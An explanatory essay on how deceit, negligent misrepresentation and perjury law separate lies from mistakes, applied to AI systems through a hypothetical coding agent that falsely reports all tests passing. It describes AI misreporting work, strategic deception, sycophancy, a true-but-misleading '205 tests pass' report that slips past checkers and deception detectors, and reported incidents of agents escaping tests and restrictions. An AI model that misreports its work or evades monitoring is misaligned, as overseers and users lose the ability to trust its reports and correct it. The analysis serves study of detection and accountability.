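# Legal standards for proving intent to deceive, applied to AI systems

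## What a finding of deceit consists of, and why AI raises the question

Deceit, or fraudulent misrepresentation, is a civil wrong in which one person tells another something false, and the other acts on it and suffers a loss as a result. It is part of the common law, the largely judge-made body of rules that England, the United States and many other countries share. Fraud and perjury (lying under oath) are related crimes. In all of these cases, a court must determine the speaker's state of mind when making a false statement. The same statement may be a lie, a careless claim or an honest mistake, and a speaker who lied has good reason to call it a mistake.

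AI systems now make false statements too, some of them in reports that people act on without checking. Engineers call some of these outputs deception and others hallucination, meaning a false output that comes from error or guessing. Choosing between the two terms requires a judgment about something very like intent. Courts have struggled to judge intent for centuries, usually without access to the speaker's mind, and it is an open question how much of their method works for AI systems.

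### The elements

A claimant in deceit has to prove five things:

- The defendant made a false statement of fact.
- The defendant had scienter, the guilty state of mind that fraud law requires. Knowledge that the statement was false is enough, and in many courts so is recklessness, for example making the statement without caring whether it was true.
- The defendant intended the recipient to act on the statement.
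- The recipient did act on it, which lawyers call reliance.
- The recipient suffered a loss as a result.

Without scienter there may still be a misrepresentation, negligent or innocent, but there is no deceit.

Perjury also requires a false statement and a guilty mind, meaning that the witness spoke falsely on purpose and not from confusion or a bad memory. The statement must also be made under oath, or its legal equivalent, and concern a material matter. A prosecutor need not show that the jury believed the witness or that anyone lost money, because the offence protects the proceedings rather than a particular victim.

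A statement is material if it could affect the decision of the person who receives it. A car seller's misstatement of the mileage is material, but a misstatement of the day the car was last washed probably is not. Testimony can meet this test for perjury even if it changed nothing. A claimant in deceit must also show that the statement influenced what he or she did.

The standard of proof is how convinced a judge or jury must be before finding a fact proved. In an ordinary civil claim, the fact must be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Many American states require "clear and convincing evidence" for civil fraud, a standard between those two. The choice of standard matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about a state of mind nearly always is.

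People rarely record their intent to deceive, so courts rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which they can infer intent. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioner's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, treats both direct and circumstantial evidence as ordinary ways for a prosecutor to prove a mental state. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes the trial judge in *R v Moloney*, an English murder case of the 1980s. The judge told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off and look into his mind" and had to go by "what he did, what he said and all the circumstances of the case".

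Ashton thinks that foresight might be easier to judge in algorithms than in people. Someone with access to an algorithm can inspect what it predicted would follow from an action, whereas a jury can only guess what a defendant foresaw. However, he notes that some algorithms learn successful behaviour without explicitly predicting any outcome. Just Security's guide describes the behaviour of generative models as largely unexplainable at present. Someone with access to a language model can inspect its internals, but these are an enormous array of numbers, none of which is labelled as intent.

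### An example with six explanations

In a hypothetical case, a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands with little supervision, to repair a company's billing software and then run its tests. Tests are small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should. The test run produces a log, which becomes part of the agent's input. The log shows that nine of the 214 tests failed, but the agent's closing message reads "all 214 tests pass". The programmer releases the repair without opening the log, and customers receive wrong invoices.

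Most of the elements are easy to establish. The log shows that the statement is false. The statement is material because no sensible programmer would release billing software with nine failing tests. The programmer relied on it, and the company lost money. The log proves very little about the remaining elements, scienter and the intent that the programmer act on the falsehood, because it shows that the correct figure was available to the agent but not what the agent did with it.

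The message is a false task report, a model's untrue account of work it did or checks it ran, whatever produced it. At least six explanations compete:

- Strategic deception: the model represents internally that nine tests failed, and produces the opposite statement because that statement will mislead the programmer into accepting the work. Of the six, this comes closest to what a court would call fraud.
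- Misreading: the log is long, the failures sit in the middle, and the last lines report that the final batch of tests passed. The model takes the batch for the whole. A tired human could do the same.
- A claim made without checking: the log plays no real part in the answer. Reports of finished programming work very often end with a line about passing tests, and the model supplies the usual line. The human counterpart is an inspector who signs the form without visiting the site.
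- Sycophancy, a model's telling users what they appear to want to hear: the programmer had written, an hour earlier, "please tell me this is finally working".
- Role-play: earlier instructions had asked for a mock status report from a cheerful engineer, and the model carried on in character after the programmer had gone back to real work.
- Chance in sampling: a language model usually writes by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, from a set of weighted possibilities. The true report may have been much the likeliest continuation and the draw simply have gone the other way.

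These categories overlap, and sycophancy can become strategic deception. A model whose training favoured agreeable answers may give a false one without representing that it is false, or it may represent the failures and suppress them to please. Only the second would look much like a lie. Role-play excuses an actor because the audience knows about the play, but here the programmer did not know of any role-play.

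Chance is the hardest of the six to assess. Just Security's guide notes that models often respond differently to the same input, so an investigator may not be able to reproduce a particular output. Suppose an investigator gives the agent the same log a hundred times and the false sentence appears three times. That rate is useful to know but doesn't settle the cause, because a model could misread a log that rarely or, like some people, deceive that rarely.

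The cause may hardly matter to the programmer, since the invoices are wrong either way, but it matters a good deal to whoever must decide what to do about the model. A clearer log format would probably fix a misreading, and requiring the agent to copy out the log's totals would catch most unchecked claims. Neither measure would be very reliable if the model produces false reports because they mislead, since it might falsify the copied totals too. In the invented case, the programmer could also have opened the log and caught the error before it did any harm. There would then be no reliance or loss, and so no claim in deceit, but the developer would have the same reason to find out why the model wrote the sentence. In this respect, anyone investigating a model is closer to a perjury prosecutor, who doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, than to a claimant seeking damages.

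### California's reporting duty

In California, such a finding can already trigger a legal duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert" the company's controls or its monitoring of the model. The conduct must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The act ties catastrophic risk to events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over a billion dollars' worth of property. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil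 penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The California Legislature defined twelve terms for this part of the act, but not "deceptive techniques", and it set no test of intent for a model. The closest it came is the word "to" in "to subvert", which could mean either that the model must have aimed to defeat the controls or that the technique need only have had that effect. The act calls for liberal construction, which favours the second, wider reading, though a court might answer that "deceptive" would add nothing if every misleading error counted.

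The clause has no standard of proof either, though the same act's whistleblower provisions do. Under those provisions, once an employee shows by a preponderance of the evidence that protected activity contributed to a reprisal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without that activity. Cal OES receives the reports, and its reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no guidance on telling deception from error.

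Elsewhere in the definitions, the legislators borrowed from criminal law. Their list of catastrophic events includes conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would amount to theft if a human had committed it, "including theft by false pretense". That crime is a form of deceit, and intent to defraud is one of its elements. Whoever applies the provision must imagine a human in the model's place, but the act does not specify whether to attribute a state of mind to that human or judge only the outward conduct.

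The billing case would fall outside the deception clause because the agent misled a customer but threatened nobody's life. It would come closer if the agent worked inside the company that trained it, the 214 tests checked the software that monitors the company's own models, and the nine failures would have exposed a gap in that monitoring. If the agent misread the log, the company would have a bug, but if the agent deceived and the gap raised catastrophic risk enough, the company would have to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting period would therefore not begin if the company settled on the innocent explanation.

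Regulators have so far had little occasion to work this out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. California took the view that the episode did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Other states may follow California's approach, since SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*. Ziosi also writes that how California sorts incident reports is one of the early choices that will shape its practice for years.

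### Shelving a model, halting a training run

Developers also act on such findings without any statute. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and showed more deception than its predecessor. She said it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. The Journal's account, the fullest available, is carried in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

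That is almost exactly the coding agent's failure. But Jain's reported remarks describe false accounts of work without identifying their cause. OpenAI may have had evidence that the model internally represented its reports as false, but it did not need such evidence to shelve the model. An agent that misreports its work more often than the previous version is a worse product whichever of the six explanations is true. The episode is good evidence that false task reports can stop a release, but it is weak evidence that anyone has established intent in a model.

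A rule that obliged developers to halt training on evidence of deception would require a finding much like a court's. The people making that finding would be under pressure, since a halt is expensive and an innocent explanation is nearly always available. Conduct is a simpler trigger because it can be established without any inference about aims. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to Mint. Network records can establish such an event. The same month, three state legislators called for a jointly negotiated and independently verified industry pact on the pace of development, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Their proposal, as KTVU reported it, does not name deception as a trigger. If such a pact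 did, its verifiers would have to agree beforehand on what proves deception.

### The model and the people behind it

Whether a model deceived is a separate question from whether the people behind it did. Suppose the coding agent merely misread its log, but the company selling it knew from its own trials that it often did this and still advertised that customers never need to check its reports. The company may then have committed deceit even though the model did not. If instead the agent's message was strategic deception, but everyone at the company honestly believed the product was reliable, then the statement was deceptive even though no person at the company deceived anyone.

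SB 53 treats deception by developers and deception by models separately. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it, but exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The clause on deceptive techniques, which concerns models, has no comparable test of good faith and reasonableness.

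A model cannot currently be a defendant because, as Ashton points out, algorithms lack the legal personhood required to commit a crime. A finding that a model deceived therefore cannot lead to a verdict against it, but it may start a reporting period, justify withholding a release or count as evidence about people. Ashton cautions that intent in an algorithm does not establish intent in its owner or creator, though it might help show what that person had in mind. Just Security's guide adds that the unpredictability of generative models arguably shields their developers from liability for crimes that require knowledge. That defence would be weaker if customers had been sending the developers logs containing failures for months.

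## How the law separates fraudulent, negligent and innocent misstatements

Courts classify a false statement mainly by what the speaker believed when making it. A speaker who does not honestly believe the statement commits fraud. One who believes it but takes too little care may be liable for negligence. A careful speaker who turns out to be wrong has made an innocent misrepresentation, which sometimes allows the other party to cancel a contract. English courts still apply the test for fraud that judges set in an 1889 dispute over trams.

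### The tramway prospectus

In 1882 Parliament authorised a company to build tramways in Plymouth and Devonport. The carriages could run on animal power and, if the Board of Trade consented, on steam. In February 1883 the directors issued a prospectus inviting the public to buy shares. It stated that the company had "the right to use steam or mechanical motive power, instead of horses", but did not mention that steam required the Board's consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused to allow steam except on certain stretches, the company went into liquidation, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

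The trial judge heard the directors testify, believed them and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. Its judges were prepared to assume the directors had sincerely believed the prospectus, but held them liable because they had no reasonable grounds for the belief. The House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889).

Lord Herschell, who gave the main judgment, held that a claimant in deceit must prove fraud, and that fraud takes three forms: making a false statement knowingly, making it without belief in its truth, or making it recklessly, "careless whether it be true or false". He regarded the third form as an example of the second, since a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. In all three, the speaker lacks an honest belief in the statement. Motive is irrelevant, so someone who knowingly tells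 a falsehood commits fraud even without wishing to cheat or injure anyone.

The word "careless" is easy to misread here because it has two senses. The directors' lawyers distinguished carelessness that leads to an untrue statement from carelessness about whether the statement is true. A clerk who means to copy a figure from the ledger but copies the wrong line is careless in the first sense, which is negligence. A clerk who writes down a figure without looking at the ledger, and would not mind if it were wrong, is careless in the second, which is fraud. Lord Justice Cotton had used the second sense in the Court of Appeal's *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), another case about a prospectus. In *Derry*, he and his colleagues also accepted the first sense by treating a lack of reasonable grounds as enough for fraud.

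Lord Herschell refused to treat carelessness as fraud, partly because of precedent. In an earlier case, a jury had found some bank directors grossly negligent but not fraudulent, and the court had refused to hold them liable in deceit. He also thought that blurring carelessness and fraud would do harm. But he reached this conclusion "with some reluctance", because he believed that people who ask the public for money ought to check what they tell it. He wrote that Parliament would have to legislate if a careless prospectus was to be a legal wrong. Parliament responded with the Directors Liability Act 1890, as LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek* notes.

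### How an unreasonable belief can still prove fraud

An honest belief is a defence to deceit however poor its grounds, but any liar can claim to have had one. A court that finds a belief groundless must still decide whether the speaker held it. Sometimes the grounds are so poor that the court will conclude he did not, whatever he swears. A speaker who shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely avoided asking about them, also has no honest belief. Lord Chelmsford went further in an 1867 case. He asked how a court could test good faith except by looking at the grounds for the belief, and concluded that stating a belief with no reasonable grounds was itself deceit. Lord Herschell accepted that the question was a fair one but rejected the conclusion, which he thought confused evidence of fraud with fraud.

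*Derry* shows how the inference works. All the directors who knew of the consent requirement had some explanation for leaving it out. Wilde, a barrister and a director of a London tramway company, testified that the Board had seen the plans before Parliament passed the Act and had raised no objection, so he took its consent to be settled in practice. Moore said the company's solicitors had told the directors that everything was in order for steam. Derry gave confused evidence to much the same effect. He said he expected consent to follow as a matter of course and had not thought about the need for it when the prospectus went out.

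Lord Herschell tested the directors' claim that they believed the statement by asking whether a reasonable man in their position would have been likely to believe it. He found some support outside their testimony. A General Hutchinson, who obviously knew the terms of the Act, had made the same mistake in a report to the Board of Trade, writing that the Act gave the company authority to use mechanical power. The directors other than Wilde had improperly taken money from the company's promoters, which gave them a possible motive to deceive. But Wilde had approved the same statement without taking any money, which weakened the suspicion against the others.

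Lord Herschell ended with "a strong conviction" that a reasonable man might well have believed what the directors said they believed. He therefore did not think their belief was especially unreasonable, although the case is famous for protecting honest but unreasonable beliefs. Lord Halsbury agreed with the result but was less satisfied. He would have liked to hear from the person who drafted the prospectus and to know how the claim about steam became so prominent.

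A court could examine the coding agent's false report in a similar way, by asking what in the log might have led a competent reader to think that all 214 tests had passed. If the last lines show a successful batch, a reader could have misread them. If the log ends with "9 failed", a human contractor who reported a clean run would look dishonest. However, Lord Herschell's test draws on "our own experience of the ways of men", and language models make some mistakes that a competent person would hardly ever make. An absurd error is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty in a model than in a person, at least until someone has measured how often that model makes the error innocently.

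### Negligent misrepresentation

*Derry* left a gap in the law for people who lose money by relying on a careless but honest statement. The House of Lords partly filled it in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), where an advertising agency had relied on a bank's favourable reference about a client that later failed. The judges accepted that a person who gives information in such circumstances can owe the recipient a duty of care, but this bank was not liable because it had given the reference "without responsibility". The Supreme Court of Canada later drew on the case to list five elements, which UBC Wiki's *Torts/Negligence Misrepresentation* sets out: a duty of care arising from a "special relationship"; an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement; negligence in making it; reasonable reliance on it; and a resulting loss.

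American courts often use section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under the rule, which vLex's guide to Arizona law, *Negligent Misrepresentation*, reproduces, people who supply false information in the course of business for others to use in their own transactions are liable for financial loss caused by justifiable reliance on it if they failed to use reasonable care "in obtaining or communicating" it. For example, an inspector could fail in obtaining the information by never visiting the site, or in communicating it by typing the wrong number after a proper inspection.

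Carelessness is much more common than lying, so the rule needs some limit on who can sue. Varsity Tutors' *Bar Exam (Uniform) • Torts* quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1931 warning about liability "to an indeterminate class". Section 552 generally restricts liability to the people, or the limited group, whom the speaker meant to guide or knew the information would reach. Auditors are a standard example because anyone might read a company's accounts. Harvard's *Economic Harm* excerpts a Massachusetts case in which an investor bought shares in a chemical company, allegedly relying on its auditors' report, and lost everything when the company went bankrupt. The judge assessed the auditors' liability under section 552.

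Negligence is also easier to prove. According to vLex's guide to South Carolina law, a fraud claim there needs clear and convincing evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment (a request that the judge decide the case without a trial), while a negligence claim needs only a "scintilla" of evidence. A claimant who suspects a lie but can't prove it therefore has good reason to allege negligence as well.

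Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests negligent misrepresentation as one model for cases in which people follow an AI system's output. His example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao thinks it is not useful for courts to ask whether a model "decided" to cause harm, because research on the internals of neural networks is too immature to serve as proof. He proposes relying instead on the log of the person's interaction with the system, and judging developers by whether their agents verify constraints, show uncertainty and check their actions against the facts.

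This approach suits the billing case fairly well. The record of the agent's commands would show whether it reran the failing tests or searched the log for the word "failed" before reporting. An investigator could compare those steps with what a competent contractor would have done, without knowing what the model represented internally. But the comparison would only reveal poor checking, so it could miss a model that checked very carefully and then deceived.

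### Innocent misrepresentation

A speaker can be honest and careful and still be wrong. The usual remedy is then rescission, which ends the contract and has each side return what it received. Lord Bramwell said in *Derry* that a material misrepresentation may allow the other party to rescind even if there was no fraud, though Peek's claim did not depend on this rule. The reason for the rule is that even a blameless speaker has no good claim to keep a bargain that rests on a false statement.

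The Student Lawyer's *Misrepresentation pre post 1967* lists four bars to rescission: the misled party has affirmed the contract, too much time has passed, the parties can't be restored to their original positions, or someone else has acquired rights in the property. A company that discovers the truth about its billing software and keeps using it for a year might well lose the right to rescind.

Section 552C of the *Restatement* goes further and allows damages for an innocent misstatement of a material fact in a sale, rental or exchange. Damages are limited to the difference between what the victim gave and the value of what they received, so the victim can't recover for later losses such as lost business. Some American courts once allowed even broader claims. Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation* includes a Nebraska case in which the court acknowledged that some of its earlier decisions had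 not required scienter for fraud. Under those decisions an innocent speaker could be liable for fraud, a result the House of Lords had rejected in *Derry*.

### The Misrepresentation Act 1967

Section 2(1) of the UK's Misrepresentation Act 1967 allows damages for a false statement without proof of fraud. It applies where one party to a contract made the statement to the other before they entered into it, and the other suffered a loss as a result. If the speaker would have had to pay damages for a fraudulent statement, he must pay them unless he proves that he believed the statement up to the time of the contract and had reasonable grounds for doing so.

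In an ordinary negligence claim, the recipient has to show what the speaker should have done differently, often without access to the speaker's files. Section 2(1) instead requires the speaker, who knows why he made the statement, to produce the reasons. If the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the speaker loses. Legislators could put a similar burden on AI developers, who hold most of the evidence about their models.

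PacLII's annotated text of the Act cites *Royscott Trust v Rogerson* (1991), in which the Court of Appeal held that damages under section 2(1) are measured as they are for fraud, so a speaker who merely failed to prove that he had been careful can owe as much as one who lied. These damages are meant to put the victim in the position he or she would have been in without the contract.

Section 2(1) might not have helped Peek. It covers statements by the other party to the contract, and a person who subscribes for shares normally contracts with the company, not with its directors. If it had applied to the directors, they would have had to prove that they had reasonable grounds for believing their statement, but Lord Herschell's view of their evidence suggests that they might have succeeded.

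### Perjury, and answers that are literally true

Perjury law also separates lies from mistakes. Sharon Dunnigan was tried for conspiring to distribute cocaine. Five witnesses described her part in the trade, and she testified that she had no part in it. She also denied selling crack cocaine to Edward Dickerson, who then testified that he had bought some from her while law enforcement officers monitored the sale. The jury convicted her, and the judge increased her sentence because she had lied under oath.

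In *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed judges to increase a defendant's sentence for false testimony at trial, but only if perjury is proved. Perjury excludes false testimony given "as a result of confusion, mistake, or faulty memory". A guilty verdict alone does not prove perjury. For example, a defendant may testify truthfully that someone threatened her, and the jury may believe her but decide that the threat was no excuse. If the defendant objects to the increase, the judge must make independent findings that cover every element of perjury. One of the two main federal perjury statutes requires the witness to act "willfully" and the other "knowingly", but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Elements Of Perjury* describes these standards as virtually identical in practice.

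A witness can also mislead without saying anything false. Samuel Bronston owned a film production company that was seeking an arrangement with its creditors. At a hearing in 1966, a creditor's lawyer asked him whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston answered, also truthfully, that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. He did not mention that he had personally held an account in Geneva for nearly five years and had drawn checks on it totaling more than $180,000.

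In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed Bronston's perjury conviction. The justices assumed that he had meant to mislead the lawyer questioning him, but the statute punishes a witness who states something "which he does not believe to be true", and Bronston believed what he had stated. The statute does not cover a true statement that implies something false. The lawyer could have exposed the evasion with one more question, and the justices thought that witnesses might be afraid to testify if juries could convict them for what their answers implied.

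The decision does not protect every answer that contains some truth. The trial judge had given the jury the example of someone who entered a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, answered "five". The person had, in a sense, entered it five times. The justices doubted that such an answer was even "technically true", because a court must judge an answer by the question it claims to answer. They treated Bronston's reply differently because it did not answer the question and should have alerted the lawyer.

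Oddly, this gives a witness who dodges the question more protection than one who answers it misleadingly. The justices conceded in a footnote that a listener may assume the witness had some reason for giving an irrelevant answer, and so take it as a denial. Bronston's questioner may have done that. The rule makes most sense where a trained lawyer has the time and authority to press the witness.

### Misleading but not false

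Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a Chicago bank, then another $20,000 and $89,000. After the bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures American bank deposits, took over collecting his debts. When he received a bill for about $269,000, including interest, he called to dispute it. He said that he had no idea where the figure came from and that he thought he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him under a statute that prohibits "any false statement" made to influence the FDIC's decisions on a loan.

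The lower courts upheld Thompson's conviction on the ground that his statements were at least misleading. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning because the statute prohibits only "false" statements, and a misleading statement can be true. Chief Justice Roberts gave the example of a doctor who truthfully but misleadingly tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died. Congress has prohibited "false or misleading" statements in many other statutes, so the Court concluded that "false" alone does not cover statements that are misleading but true.

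Thompson did not win his case outright. The justices sent it back for the appeals court to decide whether a reasonable jury could have found his statements false. Justice Jackson thought the answer was plainly yes. Both sides agreed that context matters in deciding whether a statement is false, and Thompson conceded that his answer would have been false if someone had asked him whether he had borrowed $269,000. Justice Alito gave the example of a child who has eaten twelve cookies and, when her mother asks if she ate them all, replies "I ate three". Her answer is literally true, but in context it means that she ate only three, which is false. Alito saw no clear line between statements that are false in context and those that are merely misleading, so courts will probably have to decide many cases individually.

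The wording of such statutes can determine whether a conviction is upheld, even when the evidence is strong. In June 2026, federal appeals judges ruled that the convictions of a former chief executive of the electric company ComEd and a lobbyist could not stand, because recent Supreme Court decisions had narrowed the federal bribery and false-statement laws. The judges called the evidence "significant and compelling" and allowed prosecutors to retry the case, according to the Barrington Hills Observer's *Feds free to retry ex-ComEd CEO, lobbyist in scheme to influence Madigan* (2026).

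Fraud law is much harsher than perjury law on half-truths, statements that are true as far as they go but mislead because of what they leave out. In a footnote to *Bronston*, the U.S. Supreme Court attributed the difference to who controls the information. Lawyers and judges largely decide what a witness talks about, whereas a person committing fraud usually "selects and arranges" the statements that the victim sees. Peek, for example, had no chance to cross-examine the directors about their prospectus. Even the directors' lawyers in *Derry* accepted that it would have been fraud to suppress the need for the Board's consent in order to make the offer more attractive. The directors won because the judges accepted that they had left it out for another reason.

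### The grades applied to the coding agent

| Grade | State of mind | Who must prove it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | No honest belief: the speaker knows the statement is false, does not believe it, or does not care | The claimant, in many American states by clear and convincing evidence | Damages in deceit; the victim can usually also rescind a contract |
| Negligent misrepresentation (*Hedley Byrne*, section 552) | Honest belief, but too little care | The claimant, who must usually also show a duty of care | Damages for loss caused by reasonable reliance |
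| Misrepresentation under section 2(1) of the 1967 Act | Any, unless the speaker shows honest belief on reasonable grounds | The speaker | Damages on the same measure as for fraud |
| Innocent misrepresentation | Honest belief with reasonable care | Nobody needs to prove fault; the claimant proves the false statement and its effect | Rescission, subject to bars; limited damages under section 552C |
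| Perjury | Wilful falsehood under oath | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt | Up to five years in prison under the general federal statute |
| Half-truth | Intent to create a false impression with true words | The claimant or prosecutor | May be fraud; an unresponsive but literally true answer is not perjury |

Suppose a human contractor had repaired the billing software and sent the message "all 214 tests pass". This would be fraud if the contractor had seen the nine failures, or had never opened the log and did not care what was in it. The company would have to prove one or the other. Strategic deception by the agent corresponds to seeing the failures and lying about them. A claim the agent makes without checking resembles not opening the log, but it is much less clear what "not caring" would mean in a model.

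If the contractor had read only the last lines of the log and honestly believed that everything had passed, the company would claim negligence and show that a competent contractor reads the totals. Most of the agent's misreadings would also fall under negligence, as would some of its sycophantic reports. A chance error in sampling is closer to a slip of the pen, where someone knows the right number but writes the wrong one. It involves no false belief and no wish to mislead, so it does not fit neatly into any of the grades, though a contractor who made one would probably be liable for failing to proofread.

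Section 2(1) would not apply to the original message, because the parties had already made their contract. It could apply if the contractor had sent the message to persuade the company to buy the repaired software. The contractor would then have to prove it had reasonable grounds to believe the message, which would be hard because the correct totals were in the same log. If an AI agent had written that sales message for a software vendor, the claim would be against the vendor.

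The misrepresentation would be innocent if a fault in the testing program caused it to record 214 passes when nine tests had failed. Neither the contractor nor the agent would have had any reason to doubt the result. The company might be able to rescind a purchase it made because of the report, but it would have no claim in deceit for the wrong invoices.

The contractor might later testify in a lawsuit that all the tests passed. That would be perjury if she remembered the nine failures and the point was material, but not if she had confused this test run with another, though her testimony would be false either way. A model can't take an oath, but the same distinction matters when a developer questions an agent about its earlier work. The agent may answer falsely because part of a long log has dropped out of the text it can still use.

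Now suppose the agent's message had read "205 tests pass". This is true, since nine of the 214 failed, but a programmer who does not remember the total will probably take it as good news. If the agent volunteers the sentence in its closing report, it is choosing what the reader will see, as the people who wrote the prospectus did. A human contractor who left out the failures to get the work accepted would risk liability for fraud, and one who left them out through carelessness might be liable for negligence. Even if the contractor meant no harm, the statement is not innocent in the ordinary sense, because the missing number was in the log.

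The result under the criminal statutes depends on what the programmer asked. If the question was "did all the tests pass?", the reply "205 tests pass" would resemble the child's answer about the cookies, and a court might well find it false in context. If the question was how many tests failed, the reply would avoid it, and a witness who gave that reply under oath could rely on *Bronston*. The programmer could ask again, but people hand work to coding agents partly to avoid questioning them line by line, and in an automated system there may be nobody to ask a follow-up question.

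The variant also affects how developers look for deception. A checker that compares each sentence of a report with the log would catch "all 214 tests pass" but miss "205 tests pass". A detector that looks for statements a model internally represents as false could also miss the second statement, because the model may represent it as true. To catch it, an investigator would have to work out what the reader was likely to conclude and whether the model left out the nine failures to encourage that conclusion.

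## Proving that the speaker knew the statement was false

Knowing that a statement is false is the plainest form of scienter, but this knowledge is hard to prove when the speaker denies it. Later events can be evidence of what the speaker believed when making the statement, but a belief formed afterwards does not affect guilt.

### A reasonable reading found afterwards

American pharmacies that bill the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid are often not allowed to charge more than their "usual and customary" price for a drug. In 2006 Walmart began offering 30-day supplies of many drugs for $4, and two rival chains, SuperValu and Safeway, responded with discounts. SuperValu matched a competitor's price when a customer asked, then applied it to that customer's refills. According to whistleblowers, both chains kept reporting their higher retail prices to the programmes. For a 90-day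 supply of one cholesterol drug, Safeway allegedly charged $10 in 94% of its cash sales but reported "usual and customary" prices as high as $108.

The whistleblowers sued under the False Claims Act, which imposes liability on anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for government money. A federal appeals court ruled for the companies because a reasonable person could have taken "usual and customary" to mean retail prices. The court considered this enough even if the companies themselves had understood the phrase to mean discounted prices.

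In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the defence that someone else could have honestly believed the defendant's false claim. The appeals court had accepted that defence without finding that the companies themselves had made an honest mistake. Justice Thomas wrote that knowledge under the False Claims Act depends on what defendants thought when they submitted the claim, not on "post hoc interpretations" that might have made it accurate. He relied partly on *Derry v Peek*, whose test American courts have widely adopted.

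Thomas gave the example of a driver who passes a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The driver may not know from the sign alone how fast he can go. But suppose a police officer told him earlier that day that anything over 50 mph was unreasonable, and the cars around him are going 48. If the same officer then stops him for driving 80, he can hardly argue that another driver might have read the sign differently.

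The justices did not decide what the companies had believed. SuperValu's case went to trial in February 2025, and Judge Myerscough describes the evidence in *United States of America et al v. Supervalu Inc et al* (2025). Executives testified that they had never thought price matching affected the usual and customary price. But in their emails, they had called the approach "stealthy" and worried about the "integrity" of the price they were reporting. The firms that manage drug benefits had also reminded SuperValu that the price must include any competitor's price it matched.

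The jury found that SuperValu had acted knowingly, and Judge Myerscough ruled that the emails and reminders were enough to support that finding. The False Claims Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, so the verdict does not show whether the jurors found one of these or actual knowledge. SuperValu still won because the jury was not persuaded that the false claims had cost the government anything. The court denied the whistleblowers' request for a new trial, as Bloomberg Law reported in *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers’ Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case* (2025).

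The same excuse can be made for a model's false statement. Some programmers say a test run "passed" when it merely finished without crashing, and someone might defend the coding agent's message, "all 214 tests pass", on that basis. That defense works only if this reading influenced what the agent wrote. A language model can supply a charitable reading of almost anything on request, so one that appears only after the programmer complains is very weak evidence that it influenced the original message.

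### When the statement is an opinion

Many statements are estimates, for which an honest person could give a range of answers. It is harder to prove that a speaker did not believe an estimate than to prove that they did not believe a statement of plain fact, such as the number of failed tests.

The London Inter-bank Offered Rate (LIBOR) depended on such estimates. Every working day, each bank on a panel submitted the interest rate at which it could borrow. The calculating agent discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the submissions and averaged the rest. Contracts worth more than $300 trillion used the result, so a tiny movement could be very profitable. In *R v Hayes; R v Palombo*, Lord Leggatt (2025) takes an example from an American case. A Deutsche Bank supervisor in New York told the colleague who submitted the bank's dollar rate that his traders would prefer it higher, because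 they were due payments calculated on about $15 billion. The colleague submitted 4.295% instead of 4.29%. The other seven submissions in the middle half were 4.29%, so the published rate rose to 4.29063%.

Tom Hayes, a trader, admitted asking submitters for rates that would help his trading. He said he had asked only for figures within the range a bank could honestly give, and denied asking anyone to submit a rate that was not their genuine opinion. The trial judge told the jury that if a submitter took any account of commercial advantage, the rate was, as a matter of law, not genuine or honest. Given Hayes's admission, this direction left him with no defence. The jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud in 2015, and he received 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to 11. Carlo Palombo received four years in 2019, after a trial over the equivalent euro rate in which the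 judge made essentially the same error.

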